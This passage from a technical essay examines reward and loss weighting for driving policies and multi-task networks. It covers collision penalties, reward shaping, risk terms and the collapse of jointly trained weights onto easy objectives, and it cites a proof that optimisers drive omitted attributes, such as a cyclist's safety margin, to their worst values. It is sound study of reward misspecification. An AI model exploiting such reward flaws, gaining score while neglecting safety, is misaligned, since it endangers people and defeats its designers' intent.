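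The comparison is rough, because police reports leave out minor collisions and crossing intersections is more dangerous per kilometre than average driving. But these differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000, and a car that crashed at every seventh intersection would be too dangerous to ride in.

A heavy collision penalty can also hinder training. A beginner policy crashes often, so under a realistic penalty the best behaviour it can find may be to stand still, and then it gets no practice at driving. In the published version of the study, Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) suggest that designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Either way, the final reward weighs collisions correctly. A weight that suits the beginner and never changes will be far too lenient for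 the finished policy.

### Errors that no weight corrects

Some faults are in the scores rather than the weights. Knox and colleagues give the example of a progress score equal to the share of the route covered. Whatever its weight, this score has the same average for a taxi that always stops halfway as for one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Most passengers would much rather have the second taxi.

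A missing score has the same effect as a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues judged that all ten of the rewards they examined closely lacked at least one thing that matters in driving, such as fuel use or the experience of passengers. Overlapping scores cause the opposite error. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice, and the weight on collisions understates the full penalty for them.

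Many rewards also include terms for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. Adding such hints to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Giving up a little speed to save fuel can be worthwhile because people want both, but lane position is only a means to safe driving, so giving up safety for it can bring no benefit. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping claimed this guarantee.

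Designers rarely seem to find these faults by calculation. Knox and colleagues heard from the reward designers for eight papers, all of whom had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the trained policy drove acceptably. This can tailor the reward to one training method and one length of run, leaving its behaviour with others unknown. It also biases comparisons between training methods towards the one used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when a poor result teaches designers something about what they want, and when designers are adjusting a shaping term kept separate from the true reward.

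Hand-set weights are open to inspection only if a paper gives enough detail to interpret them. To work out the exchange rate, a reader needs to know the full reward, the time step, how much later rewards are discounted and when a trip ends, as the time limit in the crowd-driving example shows. Only one of the ten papers fully stated all of these, and Knox and colleagues had to write to the papers' authors for the missing details.

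### When waiting costs more than crashing

In the earlier example of a car stuck behind an obstacle, crashing becomes the better-rewarded choice after a hundred steps of waiting. That example uses the penalties from the roundabout reward, where a hundred steps last only ten seconds.

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, argue that new weights may reduce this problem but cannot fully solve it, because the safety term is zero until impact. This is too pessimistic for the stationary car alone. Trips in the roundabout task last at most 50 seconds, so waiting loses at most 50 points, and a collision penalty of 100 would make waiting the better choice. Without a time limit or a discount on later rewards, however, a larger penalty only lengthens the wait after which a collision scores better, here from 10 seconds to 100.

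Their argument is stronger for a moving car. A car that passes a cyclist with two metres to spare and one that misses by a few centimetres both avoid a collision, so both get the same safety score. Giving that score a larger weight does not distinguish them. The policy can only learn that the near miss was dangerous from other attempts that ended in a crash.

Abouelazm and colleagues therefore add a risk term that penalises the car at every step for being too close to another road user or an obstacle. In one dimension, the penalty has the form

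$$P_{\text{risk}} = \left[\left(\frac{d - c}{r}\right)^{2} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the centres of the two objects, *c* is the distance at which they touch, and *r* is the clearance the car should keep. The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.41 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. One version of the penalty uses a fixed clearance, and another calculates the clearance from a worst case in which the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before it brakes gently. For a stationary obstacle, the paper's settings give a clearance of 5.7 metres at 4 metres per second and 9.7 metres at 6 metres per second. The car can therefore reduce its penalty by slowing down well before any collision.

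The weights on the other terms follow from an order of priority. Progress and risk share the top level, driving style comes next and comfort comes last. Each level counts a quarter as much as the one above, which gives weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. A designer therefore chooses one ratio instead of a weight for every level. The two lower weights add up to 0.31, so the lower levels cannot outweigh a full-sized change in progress, though they can outweigh a small one. Abouelazm and colleagues did not put progress last, because they expected that a car trained that way might never move.

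The experiment simulated intersections without traffic lights, with the number of other vehicles and obstacles at 50%, 75% or 100% of the maximum. The table compares the full reward to the same reward without the risk term.

| Traffic | Collisions, without and with the risk term | Road departures, without and with | Successful trips, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.5%, 19.6% | 0.2%, 7.3% | 64.0%, 73.1% |
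| 75% | 53.9%, 30.5% | 0.1%, 8.9% | 45.5%, 60.6% |
| 100% | 62.7%, 38.8% | 0.0%, 12.8% | 36.3%, 48.4% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, which appears to be the 21% in the paper's abstract. In the heaviest traffic, collisions fell by 23.9 points but road departures rose by 12.8, offsetting more than half of the gain. A single "safety" score might have concealed this trade-off. Road departures probably rose because the risk term penalises closeness to other vehicles and obstacles but not to the edge of the road, so swerving off the road became a way to escape the penalty.

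The experiment shows that a graded risk term helps when the other weights stay the same. It does not test the claim about reweighting, because Abouelazm and colleagues did not train a car with a larger collision penalty and no risk term. The new reward may also leave some incentive to crash. With the published settings, a stationary car still loses 0.125 points per step for being below its desired speed, and the penalty for a very slow collision is about 25 points. If later rewards count in full, a car that stands still for 200 steps loses as many points as it would in that collision.

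### How much the exact weights matter

How much a change in the weights alters the driving depends on how the system uses them. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that generates a fixed set of candidate trajectories and predicts how other road users will respond to them. The planner then ranks the candidates with hand-set weights on progress and comfort and with penalties for collisions and near misses.

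In such a planner the weights only rank finished trajectories, so the car's choice changes only when a weight crosses a threshold. In the cyclist example, staying behind the cyclist is better by 0.4 on safety and worse by 0.5 on progress, so the planner chooses it whenever the safety weight is more than 1.25 times the progress weight. A designer who tries only ratios between 1.5 and 5 would conclude that the weights don't matter, even though lowering the ratio to 1 would reverse the car's choice.

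During training, the weights also affect which behaviour the policy practises and how large its gradient steps are, so the effects of a small change in them can add up over thousands of updates. A weight can even determine whether an action becomes more or less probable. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025) studies a car that starts to spin on a slippery road, where even skilled drivers struggle to react perfectly. Some training methods add imitation of human drivers to reinforcement learning, with a weight on the imitation. If the driver chose a poor action, reinforcement learning makes it less probable and imitation makes it more probable, so the weight determines which effect prevails.

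Training can also be insensitive to a weight over a wide range. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on answer length, they saw almost no change. The results of a sensitivity test therefore apply mainly to the range of weights and the kind of system tested. Designers should also report each reward dimension separately, because the total score can stay level while safety falls and progress rises.

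### The cost of searching

A designer who does not trust a single calculation can train with many sets of weights and keep the best. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so only the ratios matter and the designer can require the weights to sum to one. Three objectives with positive weights in steps of 0.1 then give 36 combinations, and steps of 0.05 give 171. Five objectives in steps of 0.1 give 126.

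Each combination needs a full training run, and usually several, because results vary with the random seed. Testing 36 combinations with ten seeds each takes 360 runs. A coarse grid needs fewer runs but can miss the best compromise, as in the earlier example where changing one weight by 0.05 took the car from moderately careful to almost stationary.

An even grid also covers a narrow range of ratios between weights. With three weights in steps of 0.1, the largest possible ratio between two of them is 8 to 1. On the 500-metre route, matching the sober teenage driver would take a ratio of about 150,000 to 1 between the collision and progress weights. A designer who uses a simple collision score therefore has to search in multiples, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, to approach human standards. A graded risk score makes moderate ratios more reasonable, because it penalises the car often and for small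 faults.

The search also needs a way to decide which trained policy is best. If the designer picks the policy with the highest overall benchmark score, the choice depends on how the benchmark weighs each objective, and the search will select weights that neglect safety wherever the benchmark undervalues it. A search over hand-set weights is therefore also a kind of optimisation, but it calculates the selection score the same way for every set of weights, whereas joint training can raise the score by changing the weights used to calculate it. A designer can also set a maximum collision rate first and compare only the policies that meet it.

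### One policy for many weights

Another way to avoid hundreds of runs is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, alongside camera images. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) did this for four aspects of driving style: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and fuel efficiency. At the start of each training trip, the program gave the policy a random set of weights. It also reused recorded experience by pairing it with other weights, so one trip could teach the policy about several trade-offs. After training, a passenger can change the weights without retraining the policy.

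The policy predicts a separate future reward for each objective, and an extra term in the loss penalises it when the vector of predictions points in a different direction from the weights. To test whether the weights had the intended effect, Surmann and colleagues raised one weight at a time from 0 to 1 and drew the others at random, over 480 trips. A higher weight on speed made the car faster, and a higher weight on comfort made it slower and smoother. At one junction, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness, but stayed around 0.9 with all the weight on comfort.

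Surmann and colleagues then evaluated each trained policy on 540 sets of weights. Ordinary training would have required a separate run for each set. The driving was mediocre. Averaged over ten policies, seven routes and all the weights, the best version completed 57% of its route and had a driving score of 42 out of 100. They did not train separate policies for individual sets of weights, so it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from using one network for every trade-off. They also averaged the collision rates over all the weights, so it is unclear whether the car crashed more often when the passenger asked for aggressive driving.

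The passenger can change only the style weights, which do not affect a separate core reward covering collisions, leaving the road, crossing lanes, speeding and progress along the route. This is sensible, since a passenger in a hurry should not be able to reduce the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. But it means that only the choice of style can wait until after training. The designers still had to decide by hand, before training began, how heavily to weigh collisions against progress.

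## Why weights trained on the same loss favour the easy objective

Joint training appears to save the work of searching for weights by hand, because one run finds both the policy and the weights. But the combined loss can then fall either because the policy improves or because the weights shift away from whatever the policy does badly. Jiao and colleagues blamed this kind of shift for their planner's poor driving, and a few lines of algebra show when it happens.

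### How changing the weights lowers the loss

Let *L_i* be the loss on dimension *i*, for example one minus the score. The combined loss is

$$L = \sum_i w_i L_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Without the condition that the weights sum to one, training could reduce any set of positive losses to zero by setting every weight to zero. With the condition, *L* is an average, so it can't be lower than the smallest *L_i*, and it reaches that value when the smallest loss has all the weight. If training can choose both the weights and the policy parameters θ, the lowest possible result is

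$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{w}\,\sum_i w_i L_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_i\,\min_{\theta}\,L_i(\theta)$$

The right-hand side describes a policy trained on one dimension alone, the one where a policy can reach the lowest loss. The losses on the other dimensions can take any value. The one harmless case is when a single policy can bring every loss to zero, because that policy is also a minimum whatever the weights. Objectives in driving conflict too often for a designer to count on this.

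Training takes small steps, so it also matters which way the steps lead. Programs usually keep the weights positive and summing to one with a softmax, which gives each dimension a free parameter *a_i* and sets

$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = w_i\,(L_i - L)$$

A gradient step moves *a_i* against this derivative, so it lowers *a_i* for every dimension with an above-average loss and raises it for every one with a below-average loss. The derivative does not depend on how much a dimension matters or how much its loss could still improve.

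Ming, Xia and colleagues (2019) gave the same explanation for multi-task networks in *Dynamic Multi-Task Learning for Face Recognition with Facial Expression*. They wrote that when a hard task has a large loss, shrinking its weight is the fastest way to reduce the total loss.

### A falling loss with no learning

To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose the policy never changes. Its losses stay at 0.6 on safety, 0.4 on progress and 0.2 on comfort, and the weights start equal. To keep the arithmetic simple, we omit the factor *w_i* from the softmax update, so each step multiplies every weight by exp(−*L_i*) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

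| Steps | Safety weight | Progress weight | Comfort weight | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

After ten steps the combined loss has fallen by more than 40%, but the car drives exactly as it did at the start. The unweighted average of the three losses stays at 0.40, so tracking it would reveal the problem.

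The first step lowers the combined loss by 0.026, close to the variance of the three losses, 0.027. The two values are generally close for small steps, so changing the weights lowers the loss most when the three losses are far apart and not at all when they are equal. This also qualifies Ming and colleagues' explanation. Early in training, a policy may improve so quickly that changing the weights contributes little. Later, when progress slows, changing the weights can become the easier way to lower the loss.

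With the factor *w_i* restored, the weights start in the same direction but move more slowly. The factor also makes it hard for a small weight to recover, because a dimension with a weight of 0.01 gets only a hundredth of the gradient its loss would otherwise give it. Ming and colleagues had a related problem with their weighting method. The gradient for the weights sometimes vanished, so they normalised the softmax inputs to restore it.

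Even under the simpler update, a dimension that has lost its weight regains it slowly. After ten steps, comfort leads safety by 4 in the parameter *a_i*. If the safety loss then fell to 0.1 while the comfort loss stayed at 0.2, safety would need 40 steps to catch up. Such a fall is unlikely when safety has under 2% of the weight in the policy's gradient.

### Low losses and fast-falling losses

An "easy" objective can mean one with a low loss or one whose loss falls quickly. The gradient for the weights depends only on each loss's current value. If a loss starts at 5 and falls rapidly, its weight still shrinks until the loss drops below the average. A comfort loss stuck at 0.2 can gain weight without improving.

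How fast a loss falls affects its weight indirectly, because a loss that falls faster soon becomes the lower one. It then gains weight and a larger share of the policy gradient, so it falls faster still. Suppose safety and comfort both start at a loss of 0.6 with equal weights. At full weight, a training step would cut the safety loss by 10% and the comfort loss by 20%, and a smaller weight reduces the cut in proportion. After each step, the weights change by the same rule as before.

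| Steps | Safety weight | Safety loss, trained weights | Comfort loss, trained weights | Safety loss, equal weights | Comfort loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

By step 20 the combined loss is 0.03 with trained weights and 0.14 with fixed equal weights, so the run with trained weights looks about five times better, even though it does worse on safety. Its safety loss has almost stopped falling and would level off just above 0.36. With equal weights, the safety loss would fall to 0.08 by step 40.

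The result depends on how fast the weights change relative to the policy. If the weights in this example change a tenth as fast, the safety weight settles at about 0.3 and the safety loss keeps falling towards zero, because both losses become small before the weights have moved far. But slow weights help only if the policy can eventually do well on both dimensions. If the safety loss could never fall below 0.2 while the comfort loss went to zero, the gap between them would remain and the safety weight would still fall towards zero, but later.

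A dimension can also get worse for a time under fixed weights. *GeoMerge-OPD* (2026), a paper on combining robot skills, constructs two tasks that one model can learn perfectly. The first step on their average loss raises the loss on one task, but both losses later converge to zero. The task recovers because its weight is fixed and, with a squared loss, a larger error produces a larger corrective gradient. If the weights were trained on the same loss, the rise would also reduce the task's weight and so weaken the correction.

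### Why the zero point matters

Adding a constant to one of the losses doesn't affect training under fixed weights, because the constant has a gradient of zero and the policy receives the same update. But it does change jointly trained weights, because they depend on the value of each loss.

Subtracting 0.5 from the safety loss in the frozen example makes the losses 0.1 for safety, 0.4 for progress and 0.2 for comfort. After ten steps, safety now has a weight of 0.71, comfort 0.26 and progress 0.04. The subtraction moves only the zero point of the safety scale, so the car is no safer than before and any two trajectories still compare the same way on safety.

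The zero point of a loss is often accidental. Cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A model that guesses evenly among *K* answers has a cross-entropy of ln *K*. One of the datasets Ming and colleagues used contains 123 people and 8 facial expressions, so guessing evenly would give a loss of 4.8 on identifying people and 2.1 on identifying expressions. Identifying people therefore starts as the "hard" task simply because it has more possible answers.

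Scaling up the penalty for collisions can make a car less careful when the weights are jointly trained, although it makes the car more careful when they are fixed. Suppose that 1% of a planner's trips end in a collision and that its loss on progress is 0.4. If each collision counts as 1, the average safety loss is 0.01, so the weight moves to safety, and a policy trained on safety alone may leave the car parked. If a designer who considers collisions more serious counts each one as 100, the average safety loss is 1.0 and the weight moves to progress. After eight steps of the simple update, the change in weights has cancelled the factor of 100.

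### Maximising rewards instead of minimising losses

The algebra is the same when training maximises a weighted sum of rewards. With *R* for the combined reward,

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial a_i} = w_i\,(r_i - R)$$

and training now raises *a_i* for every dimension that scores above the average. A dimension that already has a perfect score attracts weight just as well as one that can still improve.

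The NAVSIM baseline that holds its speed and heading scores 1.00 on comfort, 0.68 on at-fault collisions and 0.58 on drivable area, for an equally weighted average of 0.75. If each step multiplies each objective's weight by exp(*r_i*), where *r_i* is its score, ten steps raise the weighted average to 0.98 and put 95% of the weight on comfort, while the car still drives straight ahead. Comfort cannot improve, so it contributes no gradient, and the policy has to learn about collisions and road edges from the remaining 5%.

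Methods such as GRPO, which compare attempts within a group, behave differently if the trained weights multiply the advantages. Subtracting the group mean makes the advantages on every dimension average to zero, so before the policy has moved, the combined objective is zero whatever the weights, and the weights receive no gradient. Once the policy begins to move, a dimension contributes more if the policy has just made the attempts that score better on it more probable. The weights then favour the dimension on which the policy is improving fastest, regardless of the absolute level of the reward. Explaining a particular collapse therefore requires knowing which quantity the program used to update the weights.

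### Penalising uneven weights

One repair adds a penalty for moving the weights away from values that the designer chose in advance. Let *p_i* be those prior weights, which also sum to one, and let *T* set the strength of the penalty. Training then minimises

$$\sum_i w_i L_i + T \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{p_i}$$

The penalty is zero when the weights equal the prior weights. If the prior weights are all equal, it is the usual entropy penalty, which favours an even spread. For fixed losses, setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

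$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{-L_i/T}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-L_j/T}}$$

The table applies this formula to the frozen losses of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Prior weights (safety, progress, comfort) | *T* | Safety weight | Progress weight | Comfort weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Equal | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
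| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The first row matches the weights after ten steps without a penalty. In general, *t* steps of the simple update from equal weights give the same weights as a penalty with *T* = 1/*t*, so stopping early can hide the fact that the weights would collapse in a longer run.

A prior that favours safety may not be enough to protect it. At *T* = 0.2, the lower loss on comfort multiplies its weight relative to safety by e², or about 7.4, which more than cancels a prior that gives safety three times the weight of comfort. A large *T* preserves safety's priority by keeping the weights close to the prior, which the designer set by hand. The designer also has to choose *T*, and any departure from the prior still favours the dimensions with low losses.

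Substituting the best weights back into the penalised loss shows what the policy is actually trained to minimise:

$$-T \log \sum_i p_i\,e^{-L_i/T}$$

This is a smooth minimum of the losses, just as the smooth worst-dimension rule is a smooth maximum of the shortfalls. As *T* grows, it approaches the sum of the losses weighted by the prior weights.

An entropy penalty did help in *Deep Analog* (2026), where a network imitates the colours of photographic film by mixing several colour tables. Without the penalty, the mixing weights collapsed onto one table. Combining a penalty with a trainable temperature restored the mixture and improved image accuracy by about 1 decibel on a standard measure. However, these weights combine parts of an output rather than objectives. All the tables served the same reconstruction task, so a fixed measure of image quality could show whether using more of them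 helped, whereas changing the weights on objectives changes the measure itself.

### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, introduced a widely used repair that treats each weight as an estimate of noise. Suppose that a network predicts several quantities, such as the distance to each point in an image, and that the errors *e* on task *k* follow a Laplace distribution with spread σ_k. The probability density of an error is then exp(−|*e*|/σ_k)/(2σ_k). Taking the negative logarithm, averaging over the data and dropping a constant gives

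$$L = \sum_k \left(\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k} + \log \sigma_k\right)$$

where *L_k* is the average absolute error, also called the L1 loss. The weight on task *k* is 1/σ_k. Training can still reduce a weight by raising σ_k, but doing so increases the logarithm. Alvar and Bajić (2019), in *Multi-Task Learning with Compressible Features for Collaborative Intelligence*, used a version of this loss to balance three image tasks against the need to compress the network's data. They describe the logarithm as a correction that discourages the trivial solution of setting a weight to zero.

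Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derived the best weights directly. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_k to zero gives

$$-\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_k} = 0, \qquad \sigma_k = L_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{L_k}$$

For the frozen losses, the weights are 1.67 for safety, 2.5 for progress and 5 for comfort, or 18%, 27% and 55% of their total. Each weighted loss equals 1. Comfort still gets three times the weight of safety, but the ratio stays at three however long training continues.

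Substituting σ_k = *L_k* reduces the total loss to the sum of log *L_k* plus a constant, so halving any one loss lowers the total by the same amount. Units no longer matter, because doubling a loss halves its weight, but the zero point still does. Subtracting 0.5 from the safety loss in the example would reduce it from 0.6 to 0.1 and raise its weight from 1.67 to 10.

The protection weakens when a loss gets close to zero. If the comfort loss fell to 0.02, its weight would be 50, or 92% of the total. The larger weight need not crowd out safety if the gradient of the comfort loss shrinks in proportion to the loss. But if the gradient stays the same size, comfort influences the policy more and more as its loss approaches zero. If the loss could reach exactly zero, the combined loss would have no lower limit, and training could in principle keep optimising that one objective forever.

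Software often uses the version for squared errors. LibMTL, a library for learning several tasks at once, sets *s* = log σ² and adds up *L*/(2e^*s*) + *s*/2 over the tasks. The best weight is then 1/(2*L*), which gives the same proportions. All the weights start at about 0.82, so they need time to adjust. Kirchdorfer and colleagues compared two sets of starting weights and found that the runs behaved alike only after about 100 passes through the data, a quarter of training. Some programs therefore control separately how fast the weights change. *AW-EL-PINNs* (2025), which applies uncertainty weighting to control problems in physics, trains the weights and the network with different optimisers and learning rates.

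Kirchdorfer and colleagues avoid the delay by calculating 1/*L_k* from each batch of data. They treat these weights as constants in the gradient step, since otherwise each weighted loss would always equal 1 and the network would receive no gradient. Their full method then passes 1/*L_k* through a softmax with an adjustable temperature *T*. With the frozen losses, *T* = 20 gives weights of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37, but *T* = 1 gives 0.03, 0.07 and 0.89. A low temperature therefore brings back much of the collapse that the logarithm prevented.

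Tasks with low losses sometimes need more weight. *Multi Task Denoiser Training for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) reports that tasks with smaller losses can stop contributing to training early and end up worse than when trained alone. One of its remedies is to weight each task by the inverse of its loss in an earlier run. The final weights in the 2017 preprint on uncertainty weighting were 43 for labelling the regions of an image, 1 for estimating depth and 0.16 for separating individual objects. Inverse weights can make large and small losses contribute equally, so a range this wide is not evidence that the network neglected the task with the smallest weight.

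Losses that are equal after weighting can still influence training unequally, though. *D2ML* (2026), a paper on drug screening, describes a model trained on three kinds of measurement. One supplied most of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in the shared part of the network. Inverse-loss weights would give that measurement the smallest weight, further reducing its share of the gradient.

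The statistical argument also fits rewards poorly. Uncertainty weighting treats a large loss as a sign of noisy data and gives it less weight, but a high collision loss may only mean that the planner has not yet learned to avoid collisions. The same problem could arise in other safety uses. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains a filter to recognise unsafe requests and explain its decisions, and uses uncertainty weighting to stop either task from dominating. If explaining had the lower loss, it would get the larger weight, although recognising unsafe requests is presumably more important.

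### Experiments with jointly trained weights

Yin and Liu (2017), in *Multi-Task Convolutional Neural Network for Pose-Invariant Face Recognition*, expected their trained weights to favour easier tasks and did not consider this a fault. Their network's main task was identifying people, and its side tasks were recognising pose, lighting and expression. A softmax, trained by the gradient of the combined loss, divided a fixed total weight among the side tasks. They kept the main task's weight at 1 and chose the side tasks' total by search, so training could not shift weight away from identifying people.

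*Dynamic Deep Multi-task Learning for Caricature-Visual Face Recognition* (Ming, Burie and Luqman, 2019) later tested a version in which all the tasks compete for weight. The network had to identify people in caricatures, identify people in photographs, and decide whether a caricature and a photograph show the same person. The table gives accuracy on the CaVI dataset.

| Task | Trained alone | Jointly trained weights | Weights pushed towards high losses |
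|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a caricature | 78.20% | 75.80% | 85.61% |
| Identify a photograph | 98.10% | 97.60% | 98.35% |
| Match a caricature to a photograph | 92.46% | 93.80% | 94.92% |

Identifying caricatures was the hard task. Joint training consistently gave it a small weight while its loss stayed high, and its accuracy ended 2.4 percentage points below that of a network trained only on identifying caricatures. Accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less, and matching improved. This agrees with the algebra, but Ming and colleagues report no repeated runs for these figures. On a second dataset, joint training was up to 2.6 percentage points better at identification than a network trained only for matching, but worse at matching.

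The companion study by Ming and colleagues adds fixed weights to the comparison. Its hard task was to decide whether two faces belong to the same person, and its other task was to recognise facial expressions. The results below are for the Oulu-CASIA dataset.

| Task | Trained alone | Fixed weights | Jointly trained weights | Weights pushed towards high losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match faces | 97.71% | 98.00% | 95.14% | 99.14% |
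| Recognise expressions | 85.42% | 89.60% | 88.89% | 89.60% |

Joint training kept the weight on face matching below 0.2, and accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with fixed weights. On another dataset, CK+, the difference was only 0.35 points. On Oulu-CASIA, every method was less accurate on the "easy" task than on the hard one. Accuracy measures different things on the two tasks, but the results show that a low training loss does not mean a network does a task well.

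The successful rule in both studies updates the weights by minimising a different quantity,

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{L_i}$$

with the losses treated as constants. A high loss has a small inverse, so the weight moves towards it. In the reported training curves, the loss on the hardest task fell, and the weight then passed to whichever task had become the hardest. If the highest loss can't fall, however, the rule gets stuck. With the frozen losses, ten steps of the simple update would put more than 99.9% of the weight on safety and keep it there. A planner might face this if some of its training scenes made a collision unavoidable.

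The two methods differ in more than the direction of the weights. In the joint training that Ming and colleagues describe, the weights depend on features that the tasks share, so training can alter those features to produce more convenient weights. The new rule avoids this side effect by training the weights separately. Some of the damage might therefore come from distorted features rather than from a small weight on the hard task. Exactly how the network trained is also uncertain, because both papers omit the task weights from the formula for its updates, although this is probably a misprint.

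Leang, Sistu and colleagues (2020) found no such damage in *Dynamic Task Weighting Methods for Multi-task Networks in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained a network to detect objects and to label every part of an image. A single parameter, trained on the combined loss, set the weights to α for labelling and 1 − α for detection. Averaged over three datasets, the combined accuracy score was 0.5818 with the learned weights, 0.5804 with hand-set weights and 0.5700 with no weighting.

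This seems to contradict the algebra, since the detection loss was 40 to 100 times as large as the labelling loss and should have lost all its weight. The weights may have changed too slowly for that to happen. Leang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001, and Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step. Training on the Cityscapes dataset took about 22,500 steps, enough to move the parameter by roughly 2.25. If α started at one half, it would have reached at most about 0.90. Detection would still have had a weight of about 0.10, and with a loss at least 40 times as large, it would have supplied most of the combined loss.

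On this estimate, joint training helped because it corrected part of a large difference in scale and then stopped. A longer run or a higher learning rate for α could have led to a collapse. Leang and colleagues suggest that keeping the weights between 0 and 1 removes the risk of extreme imbalance, but that range still allows one task to get almost all the weight.

### When a neglected objective gets worse

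A dimension with no weight doesn't directly influence the policy, but it won't necessarily get worse. That depends on whether lowering it can raise the other dimensions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so raising one eventually requires lowering another.

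"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower that attribute further, use the freed resource to raise one the reward includes, and get a higher score. The space left beside a cyclist is such a resource in driving, because a planner can often make faster progress by leaving less of it.

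Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm from driving an unmentioned attribute to its lowest value can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, the resource limit and the person's preferences must together ensure that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or unacceptable, as happens, for example, when returns diminish in a suitable way. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Road safety clearly meets the second condition, since its lowest value is a fatal crash.

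The proof assumes that raising a mentioned attribute always improves the score. Progress roughly fits this assumption until the car completes its route, but comfort on NAVSIM does not, because its score stops rising once the car meets fixed limits. If all the weight moves to progress, using up the safety margin can raise the score. If the weight moves to comfort and comfort is already perfect, using up the margin gains nothing, although safety could still decline by chance. The same near-zero safety weight can therefore lead to quite different driving.

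A softmax weight never reaches zero, but a small weight can be nearly as bad as zero. Suppose the best attainable combinations of safety *s* and progress *p* satisfy *s*² + *p*² = 1. With weights of 0.02 on safety and 0.98 on progress, the policy that maximises the weighted sum scores about 0.02 on safety.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the machine to hold constant every attribute that its objective leaves out. If the objective also matches the person's preferences over the attributes it includes, any gain in the machine's score is a real gain for the person. The second is to keep updating the objective to include the attributes that currently matter most, measured by how much the person gains per unit of resource. Each round is an improvement as long as the machine wastes no resources and moves only a short distance between updates.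 With diminishing returns, an attribute becomes more valuable as it declines, so a neglected one eventually returns to the objective. Joint training adjusts the weights in the opposite direction, because a decline in safety raises the safety loss, which tends to reduce the weight on safety.

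## The driving experiment that reported the collapse

EvaDrive, published by Jiao and colleagues in August 2025, covers the failed weights only in its appendix, in two short passages and one row of a table. The row shows much worse driving than with hand-set weights. The planner did badly on safety and also on all the easier goals, where it should have done well if it had simply given up safety for them.

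### How EvaDrive generates and grades trajectories

EvaDrive has a generator that proposes trajectories and a critic that grades them. The generator takes three camera images and the car's state as input. It drafts each trajectory one step at a time, then refines the draft by diffusion, a method that turns a noisy version into a clean one in small steps. Each round produces 64 candidate trajectories.

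The critic gives every candidate a separate reward on each dimension. A sorting procedure keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, 8.5 on average, and a sample of these guides the generator in the next round. After two rounds, the critic's rewards determine which trajectory the car follows. PDMS fell from 94.9 with two rounds to 93.6 with four, which Jiao and colleagues attribute partly to the candidates becoming too similar.

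Training is adversarial, meaning that the updates to the generator and the critic pull in opposite directions. For dimension *i*, let *V_i* be the average reward that the critic gives to generated trajectories, minus the average that it gives to human ones. The weights combine these differences into one number:

$$V = \sum_i w_i V_i, \qquad V_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[r_i]$$

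The critic's updates lower *V*, so the critic gets better at telling human driving from generated driving. The generator's updates raise *V*, so its trajectories come to resemble the human ones. The two alternate every five epochs (passes through the training data), for 30 epochs in total.

The generator's full loss also contains terms that don't depend on the weights:

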